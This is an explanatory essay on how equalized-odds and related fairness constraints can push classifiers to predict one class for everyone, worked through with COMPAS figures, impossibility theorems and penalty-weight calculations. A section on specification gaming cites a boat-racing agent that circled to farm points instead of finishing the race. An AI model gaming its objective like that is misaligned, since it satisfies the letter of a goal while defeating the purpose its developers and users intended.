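# How equal-error-rate constraints can drive a classifier to predict one class for everyone, and whether this is specification gaming

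## Equal error rates, the COMPAS data and the constant classifier

A binary classifier takes the recorded facts about a person and predicts one of two outcomes, such as whether a loan applicant will repay or default, or whether a defendant will reoffend. Lenders and courts act on these predictions, and many researchers study how to make them fair to different groups, usually defined by race or sex. One popular fairness test requires the classifier to make each kind of mistake at the same rate in every group. A developer can build that requirement into training as a hard constraint or as a penalty that grows with the difference between the groups' error rates.

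A constant, or trivial, classifier gives everyone the same answer. It meets the equal-error-rate requirement perfectly because, in every group, it makes every possible mistake of one kind and none of the other, but its answer doesn't help predict anyone's outcome. Training under a fairness constraint can produce a constant classifier or something close to it, an outcome called a collapse.

### Error rates and parity rules

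Let $Y$ be the true outcome, $\hat{Y}$ the prediction and $A$ the group, with 1 for the positive class and 0 for the negative. "Positive" implies nothing good: in criminal justice the positive class is usually the people who reoffend. Comparing $\hat{Y}$ with $Y$ sorts everybody into four cells, which together make up the confusion matrix: true positives (TP), false negatives (FN), false positives (FP) and true negatives (TN). The counts in those cells give the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the base rate $p$:

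$$FPR = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} \qquad FNR = \frac{FN}{FN+TP} \qquad p = \frac{TP+FN}{TP+FN+FP+TN}$$

The FPR is the share of truly negative people whom the classifier labels positive. The FNR is the share of truly positive people whom it labels negative, and the base rate is the share of the group that is truly positive. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right.

The FPR's denominator includes only people who are truly negative, and the FNR's only people who are truly positive, so neither formula contains the base rate. Two groups can therefore reoffend at very different rates and still have identical FPRs and FNRs.

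Three parity rules recur in the literature. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two of them, equalized odds and equal opportunity, to replace the third, an older rule called demographic parity.

- Equalized odds requires the same FPR and the same FNR in every group: $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y)$ for both $y=0$ and $y=1$.
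- Equal opportunity keeps only the half of that condition with $y=1$. It requires the same true positive rate, which is one minus the FNR.
- Demographic parity requires the classifier to label the same share of each group positive, whatever the true outcomes: $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)$.

Exact equality is rare in practice, so developers usually try to keep the parity gap small. This gap is the difference between two groups in whichever rate the rule is meant to equalise.

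Hardt and colleagues objected to demographic parity because it can forbid a perfect predictor. If more people default in one group than in the other, a classifier that is right about everybody labels different shares of the two groups positive, and so breaks the rule. Equalized odds always allows the perfect predictor, but it also allows one that predicts the same class for everyone. Hardt and colleagues note in passing that a trivial predictor that satisfies the rule is always easy to construct. They therefore add a loss function, a formula that assigns a penalty to each wrong prediction, and look for the predictor with the lowest loss that obeys the rule. The loss function alone has to rule out useless classifiers.

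### COMPAS and the dispute of 2016

The most famous arguments about these rules concern Broward County, Florida, which used risk scores from a commercial tool called COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) mainly to decide whom to release before trial. COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, turns a defendant's answers to a questionnaire into a score from 1 to 10. In *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) argued that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

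ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method behind the charge. The reporters matched scores from 2013 and 2014 to later criminal records, counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend. By these definitions, the FPR was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, while the FNR was 28% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants.

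Northpointe answered with a different measure, positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of people marked as higher risk who go on to reoffend. By ProPublica's own counts, PPV was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so a higher-risk score meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. ProPublica replied that the results look very different from the defendants' perspective, especially for those the tool wrongly marks as future criminals.

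Neither side had its sums wrong. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a single equation ties the disputed quantities together:

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\cdot(1-FNR)$$

For Black defendants, ProPublica's counts give a base rate of $p=0.514$, $PPV=0.630$ and $FNR=0.280$, which imply an FPR of 0.45. For white defendants, whose base rate is 0.394, the corresponding figures imply an FPR of 0.23. If two groups have different base rates and the same PPV, they cannot also have the same FPR and the same FNR unless prediction is perfect. Moving the cutoff does not help: some critics thought ProPublica had set the line between low and higher risk too low, but Chouldechova also found a large imbalance at the stricter cutoff they preferred.

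*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related theorem for risk scores. It considers three conditions: calibration, under which a score of 0.4 means a 40% chance of being positive in each group; equal average scores across groups for people who are truly positive; and equal average scores across groups for people who are truly negative. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The paper's example for equal base rates is a constant predictor, which puts everyone in one bin and gives them the same score.

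### Predicting that nobody reoffends

ProPublica's error rates come from a sample of 7,214 people of all races. In *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) trained their own classifiers on a smaller subset of the data with only Black and white defendants. Of the 3,175 Black defendants, 1,661 reoffended, as did 822 of the 2,103 white defendants. In total, 2,483 of the 5,278 people reoffended and 2,795 did not.

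A classifier that predicts "will not reoffend" for all of these defendants has no false positives among the 1,514 Black and 1,281 white defendants who did not reoffend, so its FPR is 0 in both groups. It also misses all 1,661 Black and 822 white reoffenders, so its FNR is 1 in both groups. The parity gap is therefore zero on both rates, which a classifier that makes real use of the data will almost never achieve.

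The constant classifier "nobody reoffends" is right for 2,795 of the 5,278 people, or 53%. This is the trivial accuracy of the data set, the highest any constant can reach, because most people in it did not reoffend. The opposite constant, "everybody reoffends", has an FPR of 1 and an FNR of 0 in both groups and is right 47% of the time. Zafar and colleagues got 66.8% from an ordinary logistic regression (a simple standard model) with no fairness constraint, so a full collapse on these data would lower accuracy by about 14 points.

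The 53% may be unreliable. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies an error in how ProPublica assembled its two-year data, which inflated the recidivism rate to 45.1% in the full file, compared with 36.2% after a simple correction. The error barely changes COMPAS's FPR and FNR, but it matters for a constant classifier, whose accuracy depends only on the base rate. In the full file, predicting that nobody reoffends is correct for 55% of people, while COMPAS is correct for 65%. With the corrected base rate and COMPAS's error rates unchanged, the figures become 64% and 66%, so COMPAS's lead shrinks from ten points to about two. If the correction is right, the standard file considerably exaggerates how much accuracy is lost when a classifier collapses to predicting that nobody reoffends.

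### The error rate that stays unequal

In ordinary speech, an "error rate" is the share of decisions that are wrong. By that measure, predicting "nobody reoffends" is wrong for 52% of Black defendants (1,661 of 3,175) and 39% of white defendants (822 of 2,103), so a rule that equalised overall error would reject it. Zafar and colleagues list the overall misclassification rate among the rates that a developer might equalise. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) calls this overall accuracy equality and says people seldom use it because it lumps false positives and false negatives together.

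The size of the gap follows from a short calculation. A group's overall error is a weighted average of its two error rates, with the base rate as the weight:

$$\text{overall error} = p\cdot FNR + (1-p)\cdot FPR$$

Suppose the classifier satisfies equalized odds, so that the FNR and FPR are the same for Black defendants (base rate $p_B$) and white defendants (base rate $p_W$). Subtracting one group's error from the other's leaves

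$$\text{gap in overall error} = (p_B - p_W)\,(FNR - FPR)$$

For "nobody reoffends" the second bracket is $1-0=1$, so the gap in overall error equals the entire difference in base rates, about 13 points. No classifier that satisfies equalized odds can have a larger gap, because both rates lie between 0 and 1, and only the two constant classifiers, which satisfy equalized odds perfectly, have a gap this large.

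By ProPublica's counts, the tool it criticised, COMPAS, was wrong about 36% of Black defendants and 33% of white defendants, a gap of three points. A constant classifier that predicts nobody will reoffend would have had a gap of twelve points on the same people. COMPAS comes much closer than the constant classifier to equal overall error rates, but it is much further from equalized odds.

Hardt and colleagues write that equalized odds "enforces that the accuracy is equally high in all demographics". This is true among reoffenders and among non-reoffenders taken separately, but overall accuracy differs between groups unless their base rates match or the false positive rate equals the false negative rate.

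The table applies several rules to the prediction "nobody reoffends", using the counts from Zafar and colleagues. The false omission rate, the counterpart of PPV for negative predictions, is the share of people labeled negative who are truly positive.

| Quantity to equalise | Black defendants | White defendants | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 0 of 1,514 (0%) | 0 of 1,281 (0%) | Always |
| FNR | 1,661 of 1,661 (100%) | 822 of 822 (100%) | Always |
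| Share labelled positive | 0 of 3,175 (0%) | 0 of 2,103 (0%) | Always |
| Overall error | 1,661 of 3,175 (52%) | 822 of 2,103 (39%) | Only if base rates match |
| False omission rate | 1,661 of 3,175 (52%) | 822 of 2,103 (39%) | Only if base rates match |
| PPV | 0 of 0 | 0 of 0 | Undefined |

A constant classifier therefore satisfies equalized odds, equal opportunity and demographic parity on any data where each group contains both outcomes, whichever outcome counts as positive. For other classifiers the choice matters, because equal opportunity constrains error rates only for the positive class. Hardt and colleagues had in mind a desirable outcome, such as repaying a loan, but the positive class in the COMPAS data is reoffending.

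Rules that compare people with the same predicted label are harder for a constant classifier to satisfy. If it predicts "nobody reoffends", there are no positive predictions, so the PPV is zero divided by zero. If it predicts "everybody reoffends", the PPV equals the base rate, 52% against 39%, and the false omission rate is undefined. Zafar and colleagues mention such a "dumb" classifier as an exception to the impossibility theorems, a way to have equal FPR, equal FNR and equal predictive value at once. The exception barely holds on the COMPAS counts, because one predictive rate is undefined and the other differs by 13 points between the groups.

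Scoring an undefined rate is a matter of convention. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, a philosophical paper, counts certain ratios as equal when division by zero leaves them undefined in both groups. A developer who extended that convention to PPV would record another pass for a classifier that never makes a positive prediction. Software that replaces zero divided by zero with zero without warning would have the same effect.

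The definitions for risk scores have no such gap. If every defendant in the table gets a score of 0.47, the base rate of the whole sample, both balance conditions hold, but calibration fails because the score is too low for Black defendants as a group and too high for white defendants.

A useless classifier can satisfy equalized odds without being constant. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* describes a tool that ignores the facts and predicts failure on parole at random for 30% of people. Its FPR is 0.30 and its FNR is 0.70 in every group, so it satisfies equalized odds. If the tool predicted failure for 50% of people instead, both rates would be 0.50, and overall error would also be equal across groups. Adding a requirement of equal overall error would therefore rule out constant classifiers wherever base rates differ, but would still allow a coin toss.

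### Specification gaming

Training searches for the classifier that gives a formula its lowest value, so it produces a constant classifier if that has the lowest value within reach. The same paper remarks that nobody would ever use a procedure that assigns one class to everyone, which is surely right for a person picking a tool by hand but doesn't carry over to training.

AI researchers call results of this general kind specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In a familiar example from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game never finished the race. It circled a lagoon hitting the same three targets and outscored human players by about 20%.

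A constant classifier under equalized odds seems similar to that boat because it satisfies the rule without serving its purpose, which is to make useful predictions that treat both groups decently. The comparison is imperfect because developers nearly always ask for accuracy as well as parity, and 53% accuracy is poor, so it is not obvious why training should produce such a classifier. It did not in the best-known experiment on COMPAS, where the constrained classifiers of Zafar and colleagues kept most of their accuracy. The questions are therefore when a demand for equal error rates produces a classifier that predicts one class for everyone, and whether that result is specification gaming, a real conflict between the rule and the data, or just a defect in the formula used for training.

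## When a constant classifier is the best that parity allows

On some data, no classifier that satisfies the parity constraint is more accurate than a constant one. If training produces a constant classifier on such data, it has found the best solution the constraint allows. In other cases, training collapses to a constant even though a more accurate classifier that also satisfies parity exists. A geometric picture from Hardt and colleagues helps to distinguish these cases.

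### The points each group can reach

A classifier's results for one group can be plotted as a point in a square, with the FPR along the bottom and the true positive rate (TPR) up the side. Perfect prediction is at the top left corner, (0, 1). The constant "nobody reoffends" is at (0, 0) and "everybody reoffends" is at (1, 1). A rule that labels a random 30% of people positive is at (0.3, 0.3), and other percentages give the rest of the diagonal between the two constants. A point above the diagonal means the classifier uses some information about the outcome.

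A developer who has one yes-or-no classifier and may adjust its answers separately in each group has four simple options: keep the answers, reverse them, replace them all with "yes" or replace them all with "no". Choosing among these at random, with suitable probabilities, can produce any point in the parallelogram whose corners are the four results. The half above the diagonal is a triangle with the diagonal as its base and the original classifier as its tip.

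Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so that point must lie in both groups' regions. Every region contains the whole diagonal, so guessing can always satisfy the rule. But if the classifier is informative in both groups, the two groups' triangles share the diagonal as a base and must overlap above it, so some shared point is better than guessing. The same holds for a score with many values, such as a credit score. Each cutoff gives a point, the points trace a curve (the ROC curve, for receiver operating characteristic), and randomising between cutoffs fills in the area below it. The shared region is the area under both groups' curves, so at each FPR the group that is harder to predict sets the limit.

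COMPAS shows how much accuracy can be lost by equalizing error rates. By ProPublica's counts, its higher-risk label has false and true positive rates of (0.45, 0.72) for Black defendants and (0.23, 0.52) for white defendants. The tip of the overlap between the two groups' achievable rates is at about (0.38, 0.62). To reach it, a developer would have to change a random one in seven of Black defendants' higher-risk labels to low-risk, and a random one in five of white defendants' low-risk labels to higher-risk. The adjusted classifier would be right for about 62% of each group. COMPAS itself is right for 64% of Black and 67% of white defendants, and predicting that nobody reoffends is right for 49% and 61%. The adjusted classifier therefore beats the constant by about 13 percentage points among Black defendants, but by only about one point among white defendants.

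Being above the diagonal does not guarantee even that. Let $p$ be the base rate of the two groups taken together. When both groups share the same FPR and TPR,

$$\text{accuracy} = p\cdot TPR + (1-p)(1-FPR)$$

This exceeds $1-p$, the accuracy of the all-negative constant, only if

$$\frac{TPR}{FPR} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

A similar condition applies to the all-positive constant. The shared COMPAS point meets both conditions when $p$ is between roughly 38% and 62%. Outside that range, a constant is the most accurate classifier that anyone can build from the COMPAS labels under equalized odds. ProPublica's uncorrected data are inside the range. The corrected recidivism rate of 36% is just outside it, but the comparison is rough because that figure covers defendants of all races. A model that used the defendants' full records could also reach points that the two-way label can't.

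Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds*, derive a ceiling that holds for every classifier, whatever its form. With exact equalized odds it is

$$\text{accuracy} \le \max(p,1-p) + \min(p,1-p)\cdot\min(d_a,d_b)$$

Here $d_a$ and $d_b$ are the largest values of TPR minus FPR that any classifier could achieve within each group, and the first term is trivial accuracy. If the features don't help predict the outcome in one group, its $d$ is zero and the ceiling drops to trivial accuracy for everyone, however predictable the other group is. For COMPAS, Zhong and Tandon estimate a ceiling of 69.5%, against a trivial accuracy of 55.75% in their version of the data. The ceiling is high, since the unconstrained logistic regression of Zafar and colleagues reached only 66.8%. It doesn't prove that a good fair classifier exists, but it does mean that this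 particular limit doesn't force a classifier to predict one class for everyone on COMPAS.

### What happens without randomness

The triangles exist only if the classifier can randomise its predictions. Without randomisation, a classifier that uses only the COMPAS label and the defendant's race has four options per group, the corners of the parallelogram. For white defendants they are (0, 0), (1, 1), (0.23, 0.52) and (0.77, 0.48). For Black defendants they are (0, 0), (1, 1), (0.45, 0.72) and (0.55, 0.28). The two groups share only (0, 0) and (1, 1), which are the constant classifiers. A court that insisted on exact equalized odds and refused to randomise would therefore have to treat everybody as high risk or everybody as low risk.

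A finer-grained score puts more points on each group's ROC curve, but doesn't guarantee that the curves share a useful one. Hardt and colleagues note that the curves may meet only at the two endpoints, where the classifier predicts one class for everyone, and that any other crossing may be a poor tradeoff between false positives and false negatives.

*Attainability and Optimality* (Tang and Zhang, 2022) gives the conditions a deterministic classifier, one that always gives the same answer for the same input, must meet to satisfy equalized odds without predicting one class for everyone. It must assign each of its two labels to some members of every group. Among people with the same true outcome, the feature values it labels positive must also cover the same total share of each group. This second condition nearly restates equalized odds in terms of features, but it helps show the difficulty,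 because a developer who picks feature values for accuracy has no reason to expect these shares to match. Randomised predictions remove the difficulty. The paper proves that, with them, any informative binary classifier can be adjusted to satisfy equalized odds and still be informative.

How much accuracy the classifier keeps depends on what the developer adjusts. Tang and Zhang show that building equalized odds into training can do at least as well as correcting yes-or-no answers afterwards, because those answers leave out information that training can use. Hardt and colleagues show that correcting afterwards does just as well if it starts from the best possible risk score.

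Equal opportunity is easier to satisfy because it requires only that the two groups have the same true positive rate. If the ROC curves are continuous, a separate cutoff for each group achieves this without randomizing any predictions.

If a classifier uses coin tosses, two defendants of the same race with identical records could get different labels, which seems hard to defend in a courtroom. An argument for coin tosses is that randomness is sometimes the only fair way to allocate something scarce that can't be divided.

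### The most accurate fair classifier can be trivial

Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021) make that defence of randomness in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, where they also prove this section's central negative result. Tang and Zhang call a predictor "non-trivial" if it uses any information at all, but Pinzón and colleagues require it to be more accurate than every constant classifier. Both theorems can therefore be true of the same data.

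Let $q$ be the probability that a person with given features, in a given group, is truly positive. If the features determine the outcome, $q$ is always 0 or 1, and a perfect classifier exists that satisfies equal opportunity. Accuracy and equal opportunity can therefore conflict only when the features leave the outcome uncertain, as they normally do in lending and criminal justice. The theorem says that whenever the features can take at least two values, there is some distribution of people on which no classifier satisfying equal opportunity, even a randomised one, is more accurate than the best constant classifier. The same is true of equalized odds, a stricter constraint that constant classifiers also satisfy.

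The proof splits the population into three blocks. Blocks 1 and 2 make up Group 0, and block 3 is all of Group 1. Block $j$ has a share $P_j$ of the population, and a share $Q_j$ of its members are truly positive. Five conditions are enough to make the constant "everybody positive" unbeatable:

- Every $P_j$ and $Q_j$ is strictly between 0 and 1.
- "Everybody positive" is more accurate than "everybody negative".
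- $Q_1 < \tfrac12$, while $Q_2$ and $Q_3$ are above $\tfrac12$.
- $Q_1 + Q_3 \ge 1$.
- $P_1Q_1 + P_2Q_2 < P_3Q_1$.

The last two look arbitrary but have a simple job. Start from "everybody positive" and look for an improvement. The only promising one is to label some of block 1 negative, since most of its members are. Doing this to a fraction $f$ of the block raises accuracy by $fP_1(1-2Q_1)$. It also misses some of Group 0's true positives, a share

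$$s = \frac{fP_1Q_1}{P_1Q_1+P_2Q_2}$$

Equal opportunity now requires the classifier to miss the same share of actual positives in Group 1, where nearly any negative label is more likely to be wrong than right. If everyone in block 3 has the same $q$, meeting this requirement lowers accuracy by $sP_3(2Q_3-1)$. The fourth condition makes $2Q_3-1$ at least as large as $1-2Q_1$, and the fifth makes $sP_3$ larger than $fP_1$, so the loss is always bigger than the gain.

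Pinzón and colleagues also give a small example, here scaled up to 800 people with one yes-or-no feature:

| Group | Feature | People | Truly positive | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 300 | 135 | 45% |
| 0 | Yes | 100 | 75 | 75% |
| 1 | No | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| 1 | Yes | 200 | 160 | 80% |

Labeling everyone positive is right 65% of the time, because 520 people are positive. With no fairness rule, the best classifier labels the 300 people in the top row negative. That corrects 165 mistakes and introduces 135, which raises accuracy to 68.75%.

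The trouble is that Group 0's TPR is now 75 out of 210, or 36%, while Group 1's is still 100%. To bring Group 1 down to 36%, the classifier has to miss about 199 of that group's 310 true positives. Even if it does this in the cheapest way, starting with the people whose feature is "No", accuracy falls to 52%. Going only part of the way doesn't help. Each percentage point off both groups' TPRs gains about half a correct prediction in Group 0 and loses about two in Group 1. The best classifier under equal opportunity is the constant, at 65%. (This example breaks the fifth condition, so the five conditions are sufficient for a trivial result but not necessary.)

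An optimiser that returns a classifier labelling everyone positive on these data has solved the problem it was given, which is relevant to whether such a collapse counts as specification gaming.

In the example, nobody in Group 1 is more likely negative than positive. Pinzón and colleagues prove that the conflict requires a group that is one-sided in this way. If each group has some people with $q$ above one half and some with $q$ below it, then a classifier exists that satisfies equal opportunity and beats every constant. To build one when the better constant is "everybody negative", they give positive labels to a random fraction of the people with $q$ above one half in each group, choosing the two fractions so that the TPRs match. Each of these labels is more likely right than wrong, so accuracy rises.

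ProPublica's COMPAS counts meet this condition. Among defendants labeled higher-risk, 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Among those labeled low-risk, about 35% of Black and 29% of white defendants did. Equal opportunity alone therefore does not force a constant classifier on those data.

The same condition is not enough for equalized odds, as an invented example shows. Suppose a disease affects 100 of 1,000 younger patients and 450 of 1,000 older ones. A test flags 60% of sick patients in both groups, but also 5% of healthy younger patients and 40% of healthy older ones. In both groups, a flagged patient is more likely sick than healthy (57% are sick among the younger, 55% among the older) and an unflagged patient is more likely healthy, so the condition holds. The test satisfies equal opportunity without adjustment and is right for 76% of patients, whereas predicting that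 nobody is sick is right for 72.5%.

Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. Among older patients, no use of the test can raise the true positive rate (TPR) above 1.5 times the false positive rate (FPR). Because 27.5% of all patients are sick, a classifier with the same TPR and FPR in both groups can be more accurate than predicting "nobody is sick" only if its TPR is more than 2.6 times its FPR. The most accurate classifier under equalized odds therefore predicts that nobody is sick. If the developer instead keeps the test's answers for older patients and adds false alarms among younger ones until the rates match, accuracy drops to 60%. This result arises from an ordinary pattern in which the outcome is rare in one group, and common but hard to predict in the other.

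### Noise aimed at one group

So far the classifier has known which group each person belongs to. Developers often withhold that information, and equalized odds can then be a far more severe constraint. Van Rooyen (2026), in *Beyond Blackwell*, gives an example with two equally large groups, each half positive, in which the decision maker sees only a yes-or-no signal about the outcome. In one version, the signal is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ for everyone. In the other, it is always right for the first group and wrong with probability $2\varepsilon$ for the second. Following the signal gives an overall error rate of $\varepsilon$ in both versions.

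When the noise is evenly spread, following the signal already satisfies equalized odds. When it all falls on the second group, hardly anything does. Let $p_1$ be the probability of a positive prediction after a "yes" signal and $p_0$ the probability after a "no". Truly negative people in the first group always produce a "no", so their FPR is $p_0$. In the second group the signal is sometimes wrong, and the FPR is $(1-2\varepsilon)p_0 + 2\varepsilon p_1$. Setting the two equal gives

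$$2\varepsilon\,(p_1-p_0)=0$$

Therefore $p_1$ must equal $p_0$, so the decision maker must ignore the signal. The error rate rises from $\varepsilon$ to one half, however small $\varepsilon$ is. With $\varepsilon$ at 5%, accuracy falls from 95% to 50%.

This result depends mainly on two features of the set-up: the decision maker doesn't know which group a person belongs to, and the error rates must be exactly equal. A decision maker who knew the group could deliberately add errors to the first group's perfect signal until it matched the second group's, for an error rate of $2\varepsilon$, or 10% in this example. Simply following the signal leaves a parity gap of 10 points. If the rule allowed a gap of two points, the decision maker could use the signal a little and be right 59% of the time. That is better than a coin toss but far below the 95% from following the signal fully, so a small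 tolerance makes this kind of collapse less severe but doesn't prevent most of the loss in accuracy.

### A fairness definition that requires a lottery

Other fairness definitions can have this effect too. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, report that path-specific fairness, a prominent definition, would make a college admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their qualifications. This result applies to the form of the definition that conditions on everything the college observes about an applicant, which includes the better-known counterfactual fairness as a special case. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) had already proved the result in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*.

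Both definitions concern causes, and neither compares error rates. Counterfactual fairness requires that an applicant's chance of admission would have been the same had the applicant belonged to another race, allowing for everything else that would have changed as a result. Path-specific fairness counts only the effects of race along chosen causal paths. In the running example, the college sees race and a test score, and the path at issue goes from race to educational opportunities, then to the score, and then to the decision.

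The proof starts with the applicant who has the highest chance of admission. If this person's race were different, the test score could have come out at any value, some more likely than others. Fairness requires the applicant's actual chance to equal the average chance over all those possible scores, weighted by likelihood. An average can equal the maximum only if every number in it is the maximum, so everybody in the other group must have that same top chance. Any other applicant would therefore have the top chance if placed in that group, so fairness requires their actual chance to equal it too. If the college has places for a share $b$ of applicants and fills them all, everyone gets in with probability $b$, which puts the classifier on the diagonal of the square of error rates.

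The argument assumes that every score is possible in the imagined world and that everything the college sees, apart from race itself, is affected by race. Nilforoshan and colleagues describe what can happen otherwise. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, it could select on age alone, though that would be little improvement. If a change of race always shifted the score by the same number of points, the college could use cutoffs that differed by that number. The theorem also does not apply to some versions of path-specific fairness, which condition on less than everything the college observes.

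Ordinary equalized odds does not generally lead to a constant classifier. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a weaker result: for almost every distribution, there is another policy that everyone who values both graduation and diversity would prefer, however they weigh the two. Corbett-Davies and colleagues illustrate how parity can do harm even when the classifier isn't constant, using synthetic records that closely mirror real hospital data. A care programme had room for about 1,000 patients. When it chose the patients most likely to have high medical costs, those enrolled included 758 who did and 205 who were Black. Equalising false negative rates between Black and white patients lowered the first number only to 747, but cut the number of Black patients to 113.

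### Adding calibration

A developer who tries to rule out constant classifiers by also requiring scores to be calibrated in each group will rule out every other imperfect predictor too, unless base rates match. This follows from the impossibility theorems of Kleinberg and Chouldechova. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows this graphically, using error rates adapted to scores. The generalized FPR is the average score among truly negative people, and the generalized FNR is the average of one minus the score among truly positive people.

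For a calibrated score in a group with base rate $p$, the two are tied together:

$$FNR = \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot FPR$$

If a group's false negative rate is plotted against its false positive rate, its calibrated scores lie on a straight line. The line runs from zero error, which is perfect prediction, to the constant score that gives everybody the group's base rate. With ProPublica's base rates, the slope is about 0.95 for Black defendants and 1.54 for white defendants. Because the slopes differ, the lines meet only at zero error, so calibrated scores can give both groups the same error rates only if prediction is perfect.

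Giving everyone in a group the same score doesn't reconcile calibration with equal error rates. To be calibrated, that score must be 0.51 for Black defendants and 0.39 for white defendants, and those scores have different error rates. Requiring calibration as well as equal error rates therefore rules out the trivial solution, but also every other imperfect one.

Pleiss and colleagues therefore ask for less. They keep calibration and equalise just one quantity, such as the generalized FPR. Given two calibrated scores that can't be improved, the only way to do this is to make the score worse for the group that has the lower error. Their method picks a random share of that group and gives those people the group's base rate instead of their own scores. The share is

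$$\alpha = \frac{g_1 - g_2}{g_{\text{const}} - g_2}$$

where $g_1$ is the rate in the group with the higher error, $g_2$ the rate in the other group, and $g_{\text{const}}$ the rate that the other group would have if everyone in it got the base rate. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the method pushes one whole group onto a constant score while the other keeps its individual predictions. Above 1, there is no solution at all.

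Pleiss and colleagues could not equalize generalized FPR (the average score of people who did not reoffend) on COMPAS while keeping the scores calibrated. Raising the rate for white defendants to the higher rate for Black defendants would have taken a score worse than the trivial one, which gives every white defendant the base rate. The trivial score has a generalized FPR of about 0.39 by ProPublica's figures, the highest a calibrated score can reach, and the rate for Black defendants was above the corresponding limit in the experiment. The obstacle was requiring calibration and equal rates together. When Pleiss and colleagues dropped calibration, they could match both error rates on the same data, either by adjusting the scores afterwards or by training with the constraint of Zafar and colleagues.

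The constraints were easier to satisfy on two other data sets. On census data about income, calibration was compatible with equal generalized FNRs for men and women, but the gap in FPRs grew. On heart disease data, where the goal was to equalize a weighted mix of the two error rates, the groups were close to equal from the start, so little had to change. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that combining calibration with an equal error rate fails when the best available scores are not much better than trivial. For COMPAS, they recommend improving predictions for the group with the higher error by using more data or more informative features.

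## How a fairness penalty can outweigh accuracy

A classifier can be useful on the COMPAS data and come close to equalized odds. Training can still produce one that predicts the same class for everyone if the training formula gives the parity gap enough weight. Developers set that weight with a fixed penalty or a constraint, and the two can give different results on the same data.

### A fixed price on the parity gap

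With a fixed penalty, training looks for the classifier with the lowest value of

$$J = \text{error} + w\cdot\text{gap}$$

where error is the share of wrong predictions and $w$ is the penalty weight. Equalized odds involves two gaps, which a developer can simply add:

$$J = \text{error} + w\,(|\text{FPR gap}| + |\text{FNR gap}|)$$

At $w=0$ training ignores fairness. At $w=1$, closing the gaps by one percentage point is worth as much as one point of accuracy. A constant classifier has no gaps, so its $J$ is just its error rate $e_0$, whatever the weight. For a classifier with a lower error rate $e$ and a total gap $g$, $J$ rises with $w$, and the constant overtakes it at

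$$w^* = \frac{e_0-e}{g}$$

The top of the fraction is the accuracy that a collapse would cost, and the bottom is the gap that it would remove.

Zafar and colleagues report the figures needed to calculate this for COMPAS. They trained one logistic regression without constraints and one with constraints on both error rates, and they adjusted another after training using the method of Hardt and colleagues. The constant classifier here predicts that nobody will reoffend.

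| Classifier | Error | FPR gap | FNR gap | Total gap | Constant wins above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.332 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.48 | $w \approx 0.29$ |
| Constrained in training | 0.339 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.14 | $w \approx 0.94$ |
| Adjusted after training | 0.355 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | $w \approx 6$ |
| Constant | 0.470 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

At a weight of 0.5, the unconstrained classifier scores 0.57, the constant 0.47, the constrained classifier 0.41 and the adjusted one 0.37. If training can find only the unconstrained classifier and the constant, it returns the constant, which has the lower score. If it can find all four, it returns the adjusted classifier, and the constant ranks third. Whether a given weight causes a collapse therefore depends on which fair classifiers training can find. When it can find all four, the unconstrained classifier is best up to a weight of about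 0.02, the constrained one from there to about 0.13, the adjusted one to about 6, and the constant above that.

The break-even weight of 6 is a rough estimate. Each of the adjusted classifier's gaps rounds to 0.01, so their total could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.03, which puts the break-even weight between about 4 and 11. The gaps are also averages over five random splits of the data, and gaps in opposite directions partly cancel when averaged.

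Training can miss a good fair classifier because the model may be too simple to express it, or may not have the defendant's race as an input, which every method in the COMPAS comparison could use. The search may also stop too early. Zafar and colleagues note that their procedure works well in practice but isn't guaranteed to find the best solution to the constrained problem.

Increasing the penalty doesn't always make a classifier fairer, either. Zafar and colleagues compared their method with a baseline that finds the people an ordinary classifier gets wrong in the group with the higher error rate, then retrains with increasingly large penalties on those mistakes. The baseline worked about as well as their method on COMPAS, but on one synthetic data set it ended with 38% accuracy and an FPR gap of 43 points. Half the people in that data set were positive, so predicting one class for everyone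 would have given 50% accuracy and no FPR gap.

### Why the switch can be abrupt

Suppose a developer blends a classifier with the constant by giving a random share $q$ of defendants the constant's answer. The error and the gaps both change in a straight line as $q$ grows, so $J$ does too:

$$J = (1-q)(e+wg) + q\,e_0$$

A straight line has its lowest point at one end, so the best choice is to use the classifier for everybody just below $w^*$ and the constant just above it. A developer who wanted only to halve the gap in this way could not do it by adjusting the weight.

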